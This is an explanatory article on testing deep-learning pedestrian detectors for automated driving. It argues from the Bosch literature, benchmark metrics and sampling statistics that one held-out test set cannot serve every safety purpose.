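# Why a learned perception function for automated driving needs several test sets

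## Perception functions, test sets and benchmark scores

The perception function of an automated vehicle is the software that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings, usually a list of objects with their types and positions. Other software uses this description to plan a path and to steer, brake or accelerate. Perception functions typically rely on a deep neural network (DNN), a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters. A training procedure computes these parameters from examples.

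*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes errors in the object list by existence (the list omits a road user), classification (a pedestrian appears as a cyclist) and state (the estimated speed is too low). Developers usually sum up such errors in one score on one test set, which consists of labelled images that they kept out of training. *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), by Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues at Robert Bosch GmbH, concludes that testing needs several test sets with different purposes.

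A simple case is a network that receives a camera image and draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each pedestrian it detects. The network processes each image independently of earlier ones. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software discards boxes that score below it. A lower threshold keeps more boxes around real pedestrians, but also more boxes that contain no pedestrian.

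### Training and the data split

In supervised training, people first label images with the correct answers, which is slow. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues report that fine labelling of the image regions in Cityscapes, a public data set of street scenes, took more than an hour and a half per image on average. The training procedure runs the network on the labelled images and computes a number, the loss, that grows with the difference between the network's boxes and the labelled ones. It then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

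A network can do well on its training images by fitting accidental features of those images. Engineers therefore divide their labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They compute the network's parameters from the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of the network, for example to decide when to stop training. They run the network on the test set only after these choices are final, to estimate how it will perform on new images. If they then pick a different version because of the test result, the test set becomes a second validation set, and its score will tend to overestimate performance on new images.

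Research practice is often looser than this. KITTI, a public data set of driving scenes, has 7,481 labelled training images, but the labels of its test images are not public. *Combining LiDAR Space Clustering and Convolutional Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2017) therefore splits the labelled images into 3,740 for training and 3,741 for validation, and reports all its results on the validation images. Training and evaluation data can also overlap. *CaTDet* (2018) trains a detector on KITTI's single images and evaluates it on KITTI's video sequences. Some images appeared in both, and removing them from the training set reduced it from 7,481 images to 4,383.

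A test score also rests on an assumption about sampling. Write f for the network, X for an image, Y for its correct labels and L for the loss. The quantity of interest is the expected loss in the field:

R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)]

The test set gives an estimate of it, the average loss over n test images:

(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This estimate is usually justified by assuming that the test images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are independent draws from the same distribution as the images the camera will record in use. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), even an approximately i.i.d. sample of road images is very difficult to obtain. The distribution also changes over time. Sensors age, and when electric scooters came onto the streets, many data sets contained none, so a detector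 would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Frames from the same video are also not independent. KITTI's tracking benchmark has 8,008 frames, but they come from 21 sequences recorded at ten frames per second. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same street, so the set carries much less information than 8,008 independent images would.

### Scoring the boxes

To score the pedestrian network, a program compares its boxes with the labelled boxes. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Suppose a labelled pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the network draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. KITTI requires an overlap of 50% for pedestrians and 70% for cars, so this box counts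 as correct but would not if the object were a car. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33, and the program records two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection.

A true positive (TP) is a match between a predicted box and a labelled object. A false positive (FP) is a predicted box without a match, and a false negative (FN) is a labelled object without one. A second box on the same pedestrian normally counts as a false positive. Nobody can count true negatives, as Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, explains, because an object list represents the absence of objects only implicitly. Two ratios follow from the counts:

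- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the boxes that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the pedestrians that the network found.

Both ratios change with the confidence threshold. Average precision combines all thresholds into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the network returns five boxes:

| Confidence of box | Correct? | Precision down to this box | Recall down to this box |
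|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Each of the three correct boxes raises recall by a quarter, and the precision at those boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The network never finds the fourth pedestrian, which counts as 0. Average precision is then (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes. If the same network reached 0.81 on cars, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.75. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve.

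Many pedestrian benchmarks instead use the log-average miss rate, where a lower score is better. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. The log-average is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds, which allow from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image.

All of these measures give every labelled pedestrian the same weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) examines a KITTI scene with nine objects. The detector finds five and produces no false boxes, so precision is 100% and recall is 56%. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist, and the paper's proposed safety score, which includes a factor for collision severity, falls to zero. This is one scene, and the zero follows directly from how the factor is defined. But recall would still have been 56% if all four missed objects had been parked cars far down the street.

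### What public benchmarks were built for

A public benchmark consists of a fixed data set, a fixed scoring rule and, usually, a published ranking. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) explains that individual papers tend to show only a narrow view of the competing methods, while an official benchmark that collects results from all of them lets authors and reviewers put a new method in context. For this purpose, using the same images and scoring rule for every method matters much more than whether the images resemble the roads on which a particular car will drive.

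Hoss and colleagues contrast benchmarks with safety testing. Benchmarks typically rank algorithms, and the test criterion is usually that a new algorithm should rank above the older ones. Benchmark providers typically record a diverse set of road users but do not set out to capture safety-relevant situations.

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) measured how far a ranking can depart from safety. They used CityPersons, a pedestrian data set built on Cityscapes. Its usual ranking counts only a "reasonable" subset, pedestrians whose boxes are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, and this rule can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. They instead defined a foreground group of clearly visible pedestrians at least 190 pixels tall. That height corresponds to about 22 metres, which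 they calculate as the distance needed for emergency braking from 30 km/h. They trained four detector designs eleven times each and computed the log-average miss rate for both groups. For the foreground score, they counted only "ghost" boxes, those unrelated to any pedestrian, as false positives.

| Detector design | Usual score, mean (%) | Foreground score, mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
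| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 1.9 |

The same design ranks first in both columns, so the benchmark is a fair guide to the top place, but the order of the other three reverses. These rankings are somewhat uncertain because several confidence intervals overlap and the foreground group has only 348 pedestrians. Each final network was also chosen by its usual score on the same images used for the reported results, which favours the usual-score column.

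A vehicle has to run at one threshold, and a score averaged over many thresholds is a poor guide to performance at any one of them. Even at a threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 networks still missed a foreground pedestrian. When each network ran at the threshold where it missed the fewest foreground pedestrians, even the network with the fewest ghost boxes produced 0.48 per image, or about one every two images, which is too many for an emergency brake that reacts to each one to be usable.

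### Safe enough for a stated use

Whether the pedestrian network is safe enough can be judged only by knowing where and when the car will drive. Engineers write this down as the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions of place, environment and time of day. In the example, the ODD might be city streets by day, at up to 30 km/h, without heavy rain. An ODD describes these conditions in words and does not specify them at the level of pixels.

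Once engineers know what a perception function will be used for, they can write requirements that it passes or fails. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) concerns an emergency braking system that combines a radar with a learned pedestrian detector. The detector must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar estimates a time to collision below 4 seconds. The paper checks the 4-second threshold against braking distances at different speeds. A mean average precision of 0.75 would not show whether the detector meets this requirement.

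The SMIRK document is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results serve as evidence for particular claims in a safety case. Manufacturers who follow UL 4600, a voluntary industry standard for autonomous products, make such claims. According to Hoss and colleagues, who reviewed the standard's voting version, manufacturers must support the claim of acceptable perception performance with at least the false negative and false positive rates, but the standard does not prescribe the tests. The ISO standards for road vehicles do not specify much of the testing either.

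Safety engineers commonly treat risk as the product of exposure (how often a situation occurs) and severity (how bad the outcome is). Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues point out that standard loss functions weight every example equally, so they reflect exposure through how often each situation appears in the data, but do not account for severity unless someone adds it.

### The test oracle and the meaning of "pedestrian"

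Every test needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output is correct. For the pedestrian network, the oracle is the labels plus the matching rule, and it involves more choices than the IoU threshold. Hoss gives the example of a detector that finds only the rear end of a truck. The overlap is too small for a match, so the detection counts as a false positive and the truck as a false negative, although the rear end is the part that matters to the car behind. Another oracle might exclude everyone more than 20 metres from the road, including a pedestrian who is running towards the intersection.

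A general oracle would need a definition of "pedestrian" that a machine could check, and nobody has one. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) illustrates the problem with dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary defines "person" in terms of "human", and each new term needs its own definition.

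According to Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a complete definition of "pedestrian" would give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture, is sufficient with high likelihood but not necessary, since a pedestrian may use a wheelchair or have only one arm. Being less than 8 feet tall is necessary with high likelihood but far from sufficient. The sufficient condition also depends on "leg" and "arm", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

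Salay and Czarnecki observe that engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and program it with suitable sensors. This stricter requirement may be enough for avoiding collisions, but to predict what an obstacle will do next, the car must also distinguish a pedestrian, who may change direction at any moment, from a fixed object such as a bollard.

The function therefore has to be defined by examples. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues describe labels as "point-wise specifications", meaning that each label gives the correct output for exactly one image. The white paper so treats the data set as part of the system's specification and says it should be complete and correct, like any written requirement. If no image in the data shows a wheelchair user, the requirement to detect wheelchair users is missing from the examples, and no test on those images can reveal the gap.

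### Testing the network and testing the vehicle

Engineers can test the network by itself or as part of a larger system. In the smallest set-up that Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues describe, engineers feed images directly to the network and compare its output with the labels. They can add the camera hardware, so that the test includes the effects of the lens and image sensor, or simulate images from a description of a scene. The largest set-up covers sensing, planning and acting together. It has to run in a closed loop, because the car's braking changes what the camera records next.

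The network can make an error without the vehicle making one. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car stops anyway. A missed pedestrian may be too far away to matter, or another sensor may detect the same person. A correct detection can also lead to danger if the software gets the road user's speed wrong. A test of the network alone therefore cannot establish that the car is safe, but engineers can repeat it on the same recordings after every software update and trace a failure to the component that caused it. Counts of true and false detections can also be relevant to driving. Hoss cites work by Schreier and colleagues in which simple metrics like these predicted driving performance better than metrics designed around the planning software.

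Testing the pedestrian network alone therefore makes sense if the test images are suitable. Every score described above compares the network's output with labels on images that somebody selected. KITTI and CityPersons supply labelled images for ranking detectors, but neither was made for a particular car in a particular ODD. The engineer who writes the safety case still has to determine which test images would justify trust in this function.

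## The conceptual argument: one set cannot serve every test purpose

Software engineers usually choose test inputs by dividing the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups that a program should treat alike, and testing a few inputs from each class. A program that works out bus fares from a passenger's age can be tested with one or two ages from each fare band. Camera images do not divide up this way, because two photographs of the same empty street can differ in almost every pixel, while a change to a few hundred pixels can add a child at the kerb. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues note that pixels offer no good way to define such classes, except for very small changes to a single image. Engineers therefore cannot build a complete test set by sampling from each class, and have to choose images according to what the test is for.

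### From open questions to several test sets

In 2019 three Bosch engineers, Matthias Woehrle, Christoph Gladisch and Christian Heinzemann, presented a workshop paper listing open research questions about testing learned vision functions, to start a discussion between the fields of software testing, machine learning and computer vision. Two years later they and three colleagues, including Abrecht and Gauerhof, expanded the paper into a review of the field. They added a section on test adequacy (how to judge whether a test set is good enough) and concluded that engineers need several test sets. The practice was older, and they credited practitioners such as Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla. He had described growing collections of chosen images, each with its own condition that the network must meet, much like the unit tests of an ordinary program.

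The argument is spread across the review. Put in order, its steps are:

1. Nobody can write a complete specification of the perception task. Engineers have to test the network on labelled examples and on partial specifications, such as the rule that a slightly darker image should give the same boxes.
2. A safety case has to answer several different questions about the network, and each question gives a test its purpose.
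3. A test combines an input with an oracle, and the choice of one restricts the choice of the other.
4. A good result for one purpose does not make up for a bad result for another.
5. Engineers therefore need several test sets, each combining inputs and an oracle for one purpose, and the network has to meet the acceptance criterion of every set.

The argument depends most on step 3. If the oracle requires the boxes to shift with the image, the inputs must be pairs of original and shifted images. If it requires low confidence, the inputs must be images that warrant low confidence. Step 4 is a principle of safety engineering, not a finding about networks. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues hold that no gain in average performance makes up for unreliable confidence values or brittleness, meaning large changes in output after small changes in input. Someone who rejected this principle could merge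 all the results into one weighted score.

The review distinguishes three kinds of test purpose. Tests of average behaviour produce a figure such as the mean IoU over a test set. Tests of exceptional behaviour check, for example, whether the network outputs high uncertainty on inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution data). Tests of specified behaviour check a stated requirement in a particular use case, such as detecting a relevant pedestrian who is still far away.

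The correct result for a single image can depend on the purpose of the test. Suppose the pedestrian network receives an image of a person crossing in heavy rain, which the ODD excludes. The image does not belong in a test of average behaviour within the ODD. In a test of exceptional behaviour, the network can miss the person and still pass, provided it signals that it is uncertain. The review calls this a negative test case, meaning that the engineers expect the network to fail in a particular way. If the manufacturer later extends the ODD to heavy rain and requires the network to detect everyone in the car's path, the same output fails the test.

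### Eight example test sets

The review closes with eight example sets, numbered TS0 to TS7.

| Test set | Purpose | Inputs | What engineers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS0: standard set | Average performance | Ordinary held-out data, possibly in separate versions for development and release | The usual performance scores |
| TS1: invariance in the domain | Robustness to known variations within the ODD | Synthetic images that cover a model of the ODD, from a generator validated against real data | Whether performance stays level across conditions |
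| TS2: DNN corner cases | The network's behaviour in rare cases | Newly selected and labelled real images | Finer scores, for example by each pedestrian's relevance to the car |
| TS3: system corner cases | The network's contribution to the vehicle's behaviour in rare cases | Rare driving situations in a closed-loop simulator | The network's behaviour as the situation unfolds |
| TS4: vision hazards | Worst-case behaviour under known visual hazards | Real images with hazard annotations, as in the WildDash data set | Robustness to each hazard |
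| TS5: input perturbations | Robustness to changes in a single image | Real images that software has altered | Whether the output stays the same, or changes as it should |
| TS6: controlled distributional shift | Robustness to small changes in the data | Unaltered images from a related source, such as another camera | The change in performance |
| TS7: spatio-temporal consistency | Stability over time | Sequences of real images from test drives | Whether detected objects move plausibly between frames |

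For TS2, the review suggests active learning, in which an algorithm picks the unlabelled images whose labels are likely to be most useful. Labelling limits how much real data can be used, so the choice of images to label largely determines what the set contains.

Most of these examples fall into four types. TS0 is a performance set, used to estimate average performance in the field. TS1 is a coverage set, built to include every listed condition in the ODD. TS2, TS3 and TS4 are corner-case sets, built from rare or difficult inputs. TS5 is a robustness set, made of images altered in a controlled way, and TS6 serves a similar purpose with unaltered images. A test-set portfolio is a planned collection of such sets, each with its own purpose, construction rule and pass criterion.

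According to the review, TS0 addresses none of the safety concerns it considers, but remains a minimum requirement because robustness matters little if a network fails on ordinary images. The list of eight sets is not exhaustive. TS6 covers only small shifts, and no set consists mainly of strongly out-of-distribution data, although the review's own example of exceptional behaviour requires such data.

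The review uses "test set" for a combination of inputs and an oracle, so two test sets can share images. Frames from one test drive can be used in TS0, when the network's boxes are compared with labels, and in TS7, when software compares the boxes in successive frames. The conclusion that engineers need several test sets therefore does not require eight separate collections of images. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues base that conclusion on reasoning and a survey of methods. They report no experiment in which a portfolio of test sets found more dangerous faults than a single set of the same cost, and they describe measures of test adequacy as still at an early stage.

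### Two models and one score

A single score can mislead, as an invented example shows. A test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 are hard to detect. Model A finds 99% of the easy pedestrians and 50% of the hard ones, while Model B finds 98% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Model A has the higher overall detection rate, 98.0% against 97.8%, even though it misses 100 of the hard pedestrians and Model B misses only 20.

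| | Pedestrians | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,800 | 98 | 196 |
| Hard | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 198 | 216 |
| Overall recall | | 98.02% | 97.84% |

A has higher overall recall than B because it misses 98 fewer easy pedestrians, though it misses 80 more hard ones. B is the better choice if missing a hard pedestrian is at least 1.23 times as serious as missing an easy one.

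A's lead is also fragile, since B would overtake it if hard pedestrians made up more than 2.44% of the set instead of 2%. The lead could even be due to chance. A has only 18 fewer misses in total, and this difference would typically vary by about 20 from one sample to the next if the pedestrians were independent draws and the two models' errors were unrelated. The gap of 80 misses among the hard pedestrians is nearly ten times its typical variation. It is the only difference between the models that the data clearly support, and the single score hides it.

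B is not necessarily safer, because failing to detect a hard pedestrian is not always dangerous. A pedestrian may be hard to detect because she is far away. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres ahead, an error that is very unlikely to affect safety. If most of the 200 hard pedestrians were that far away, A might be the better choice. To decide, an engineer needs to know why those pedestrians are hard to detect and where they are standing.

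Real systems can show the same pattern. Zhang and others, cited by Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues, studied stereo vision, which estimates distance using images from two cameras. They tested specific hazards, such as transparent objects and surfaces without texture, and found that algorithms with better average performance did not necessarily handle the hazards better. The change in ranking that Feifel, Franke and colleagues found among pedestrian detectors is a milder case.

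The example also assumes that somebody has marked the 200 hard pedestrians. If every label just reads "pedestrian", engineers can calculate A's overall 98.02% but not its 50% on the hard pedestrians. This problem, known as hidden stratification, occurs when a model does badly on a subgroup of a class and the labels do not distinguish that subgroup from the rest. TS1 is partly a response to it. Engineers vary one known condition at a time and look for a drop in performance, rather than relying on the average to reveal a weak subgroup.

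### Where the purposes conflict

A performance set has to match the frequencies of conditions in the ODD, and a corner-case set has to depart from them. If engineers added hard pedestrians to the example until half the set was hard, A would score 74.5% and B 94%. Both figures would be far below the models' average performance on a road where 2% of pedestrians are hard. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a similar contrast across machine learning. Typical benchmark sets are samples from a larger data set and inherit its frequencies, whereas the designers of test suites map out the types of input and check how well a system handles them. The two sets also differ in where engineers can best record them. Hoss and colleagues explain that engineers can record many different scenarios on public roads with little effort per scenario, but have little influence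 over the details. On a proving ground, they can set up the specific scenario they want.

Labels that suffice for one purpose can be inadequate or unnecessary for another. Computing average precision requires only a box around each pedestrian. A score that depends on relevance also needs each person's distance, which may require a second sensor such as a lidar, and possibly their direction of movement. Robustness tests often need no labels. Software darkens an image and checks that the boxes stay where they were (invariance), or shifts the image 10 pixels to the right and checks that the boxes shift by the same amount (equivariance). Such a test cannot show that the original boxes were correct, because a network that detects nobody in either image passes both checks.

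The same output can also count as a success in one test and a problem in another. In a performance test, a correct box is a success even if its confidence score was barely high enough to keep it. Willers and colleagues recommend analysing such uncertain cases along with the errors, because the network may have been right by luck and could be wrong on the next similar image. Missing a pedestrian in one frame is an error in a test of single images but may be harmless in a test of sequences, since tracking software can bridge a short gap. Missing the same pedestrian in several consecutive frames is much more serious. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and Willers and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases the value that separates a safe network from an unsafe one cannot be calculated.

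The sharpest conflict arises when developers reuse a test set during development. To repair a weakness, they need to look at the images on which the network failed, collect similar ones, retrain the network and test it again. Each cycle gives the test images more influence on the network, even if none of them ever enters the training set. But estimating field performance requires images that have had no influence on the network, a condition that *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) states formally.

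Test data stored separately from the training data may still not be independent of it, because neighbouring video frames and recordings from the same streets can be very similar. Willers and colleagues therefore suggest recording test data on different days and in different places from the training data. In Cityscapes, each city appears in only one part of the data. For the final evaluation, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues describe a hold-out set that developers never receive. Even a hidden set loses some of its value if developers repeatedly submit models and see the scores. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues cite research on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, which found that this kind of leakage does not necessarily lead developers to choose the wrong model but can make the performance estimate unreliable. A reused set may therefore still be good enough for ranking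 versions of a network when its performance estimates are too unreliable for a safety case.

### Test data in the safety-concern catalogues

Bosch engineers have also compiled two catalogues of what can go wrong when a vehicle relies on a DNN. Willers and colleagues listed nine "safety concerns" in 2020, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues revised the list to fourteen. A safety concern is a source of weakness in the network, and the weakness may stay hidden until some condition triggers it. For example, if the training data contain few wheelchair users, the network may detect them poorly, but this causes no failure until the car encounters one.

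According to the 2020 catalogue, capturing rare situations by chance would take an impractical amount of driving. Adding them on purpose to the set that measures general performance may be problematic, because that set would then no longer be an i.i.d. sample of the images the network meets in use. Engineers could put them in a separate set, but Willers and colleagues argue that engineers can hardly know in advance which situations will be critical for a network, because it responds to patterns in pixel values and not to the meaning of a scene. For example, a network may easily handle a foggy junction that worries a human driver but fail on an ordinary street with an unusual pattern of shadows.

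Because of this difficulty, passing a corner-case set shows only that a network has handled the situations its testers thought of. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues similarly concede that people divide up inputs by intuition, while a network learns its own division from the data. Willers and colleagues respond by combining targeted tests for known or predictable critical cases with randomly collected field data, which may reveal problems that nobody predicted. Since a random sample will contain few of the known critical cases and a targeted set will contain few unpredicted problems, this reasoning supports collecting test data in at least two ways.

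The 2023 catalogue by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues states more directly that a strong safety argument may require various test sets, and slices of them, that need not be i.i.d. samples of the domain. A slice is the part of a test set that shares a property, such as all pedestrians at night. One example is a set of relevant pedestrian interactions on which Lyssenko and others measured how unstable a detector's output was over consecutive predictions. Abrecht and colleagues also warn that a test set meant to estimate average performance in the field is unreliable if it has too many large, unobstructed objects, which make it too easy.

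The value of data depends on its purpose. If images come from a different camera than the one in the production car, a score on them is a poor estimate of performance in that car. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues call this a domain mismatch, a difference between the development data and the data encountered in operation, but they add that the same images, used carefully, can serve as a form of robustness testing.

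Stephanie Abrecht co-wrote both catalogues and the 2021 review, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions, though also mainly by argument. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, by Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues at Google Research (2021), is not specifically about cars. It argues that measuring a model's likelihood of error against a reference distribution discourages developers from looking for corner cases with severe effects, and it points to software engineering, where testers have long deliberately stressed systems. *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation* concludes that the usual evaluation on held-out examples cannot replace further testing, partly because small changes to an input can cause misclassification. Its examples include "do not enter" signs that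 are bent, faded or covered in stickers.

### One large set with labelled slices

An engineer could accept most of this and still want a single, very large collection of images, with labels for each pedestrian's distance, visibility, clothing and lighting. Software would compute a score for every slice, and each slice would have its own pass mark. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues themselves write that a slice-based evaluation is always possible for groups of people who are underrepresented in the ODD.

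This proposal fully resolves the two-model example, because a separate score for the 200 hard pedestrians was enough to reveal A's weakness even though they were in the same set as the easy ones. The example is therefore an argument against relying on a single score, not against using a single set. Differences in severity do not require separate sets either, because engineers can give dangerous errors more weight or a stricter pass mark within one set. The cost of extra labels does not decide between slices and separate sets, since a corner-case set of pedestrians at night needs the label "night" just as much as a slice does.

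Rarity is harder to deal with. Suppose a requirement concerns partly hidden wheelchair users at dusk, and one pedestrian in 100,000 fits that description. A random set of 10,000 pedestrians has about a 90% chance of containing none, and engineers would need some 10 million labelled pedestrians to expect 100 examples. Better labelling cannot supply the missing images, so the engineers have to search for such people or stage the scene. The enlarged collection then overstates how common they are, but if the engineers know by how much, they can correct the average by giving the added images less weight. Rarity is thus a good reason to collect data separately, but the images can be stored in the same database.

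Slices of ordinary recordings can also point to the wrong cause. Gannamaneni's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* explains that a low score for one feature may come from its interaction with others, such as location, contrast and occlusion. Suppose a network finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 75% at night, whatever they wear. If three quarters of the pedestrians in dark clothes appear at night, and three quarters of those in light clothes appear by day, the network will find 80% of the first group and 90% of the second. Clothing will seem to matter although it has no effect. Engineers can compare dark and light clothes separately by day and by night, but every further condition makes the slices smaller, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. With a simulator, they can change the clothes and keep everything else the same.

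Simulated and altered images can be stored in the same database as recordings. In closed-loop tests, however, each image depends on how the simulated car has reacted so far. The images in TS3 therefore do not exist until the test runs, so they cannot be part of a set assembled beforehand.

Different purposes also still require different oracles, though the disagreement here is partly about what counts as a test set. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues use the term for a selection of inputs with its own purpose and oracle. In that sense, a single set is already several test sets if its slices have separate oracles, such as labelled boxes for one, agreement between original and altered images for another, and low confidence for a third. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) examines 15 metrics for selecting inputs from a common pool that may mix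 ordinary and out-of-distribution data. It defines three testing objectives, including fault detection, and gives each its own evaluation criteria. Different purposes are an assumption of this design, so it does not by itself show that a vehicle needs several test sets.

The strongest practical reason for separate test sets is that they need different access rules. Developers learn most from a corner-case slice when they can open the images, study the failures and train the network on similar scenes. After that, neither the slice nor any overall score that includes it gives an unbiased estimate. Better results on the repaired cases may also hide worse performance elsewhere. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) reports that some language models learned degenerate solutions that passed a suite of targeted tests but performed very badly on ordinary i.i.d.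 data. Similarly, a pedestrian detector could pass a corner-case test that counts only misses by drawing boxes all over the image. To notice such damage, engineers need ordinary images that played no part in the repair. They can store these in the same database as the corner cases, but developers must have access only to the corner cases.

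## Statistical theory: what a representative sample can show

How far engineers can trust an estimate from a performance set depends on how they collect the set and how many independent examples it contains.

### Building a performance set

Engineers first choose the unit of sampling, or what counts as one trial, which could be a frame, a pedestrian or a whole drive. For an emergency brake, a sensible unit is the encounter, in which the car approaches one pedestrian, from the moment the person becomes visible until it is too late to brake. They then define a miss, for example as an encounter in which the network never detects the person in three consecutive frames. A network that fails to detect people in 2% of frames may miss far fewer than 2% of encounters, because each encounter contains many frames in which it can detect the person.

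Engineers next choose where and when to record. For the example ODD of city streets by day, they can list the streets and hours, estimate how often the cars will use each street at each hour, and draw drives at random in proportion to those estimates. The sample must match how often conditions occur together, not only how often each occurs. If 10% of driving takes place in light rain and 10% at dusk, the two coincide in 1% of driving when they are unrelated, but in 5% if half of the driving in light rain takes place at dusk.

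Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested how much such dependencies matter. They divide the ODD into partitions, such as teenagers between 0.8 and 1.65 metres tall, and assign each partition a probability, using public statistics where they can. In one experiment, they tested a network that classifies attributes of pedestrians, drawing test images from its data set in several ways. The developer's accuracy figure was about 0.955. Drawing evenly across the categories gave a clearly different accuracy. Matching the frequency of each attribute came closer to the developer's figure, and modelling the dependencies between attributes came closer still. The experiment shows that correct frequencies reproduce the developer's figure, but it doesn't show that this figure would hold on a street, because all the images came from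 the training data set.

Engineers then separate the performance set from the development data by place and by recording, so that no street or drive contributes to both.

The labels must be much more accurate than the network. If labellers make one error per 1,000 pedestrians, a test set of 30,000 pedestrians contains about 30 wrong labels, while a network with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 misses only about three of them. Rechecking every image on which the network and the labels disagree removes errors wrongly attributed to the network, but it cannot reveal a person whom both the labeller and the network missed. A second labeller therefore has to label the images without seeing the first labels or the network's boxes.

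Finally, the engineers fix the pass criterion and lock the set until the network is ready for its final test.

### The bound after a test without a miss

Let p be the true probability that the network misses a pedestrian, and suppose it detects everyone in n independent encounters. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

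(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers therefore need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The 95% means that a network with a miss rate above the bound would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that this particular network has a 95% probability of being good enough.

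A test that allows no misses can fail a network that meets the requirement. A network with a true miss rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 30,000 encounters. To allow one miss and keep the same confidence, the engineers need about 47,000 encounters.

The bound also applies only to the average over the ODD. Suppose a condition such as a partly hidden wheelchair affects 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The set of 30,000 then contains about 30 such pedestrians, and detecting all 30 supports only the claim that the group's miss rate is below 9.5%. To support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 for this group, the engineers need 30,000 such pedestrians, which would take about 30 million random encounters to collect.

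*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that labelling a frame costs between €0.775 and €22.50, depending on wages and on whether the labeller draws boxes or marks every region. At one frame per encounter, labelling 30,000 encounters would cost between about €23,000 and €675,000, and labelling 30 million would cost a thousand times as much.

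Less ambitious claims need fewer examples. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a developer's claim that a network fails in 5% of cases, give or take half a percentage point, requires 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. They accept a 20% chance of passing a false claim, which is lenient for a safety case. The number of tests applies to a single partition of the ODD.

### Correlated frames

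The bound assumes independent trials, and successive video frames are far from independent. Suppose a pedestrian appears in m frames, the outcome in each frame has variance σ², and every pair of outcomes has correlation r. The variance of their average is:

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the m frames were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. A correlation of r between frames multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the frame count by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent frames.

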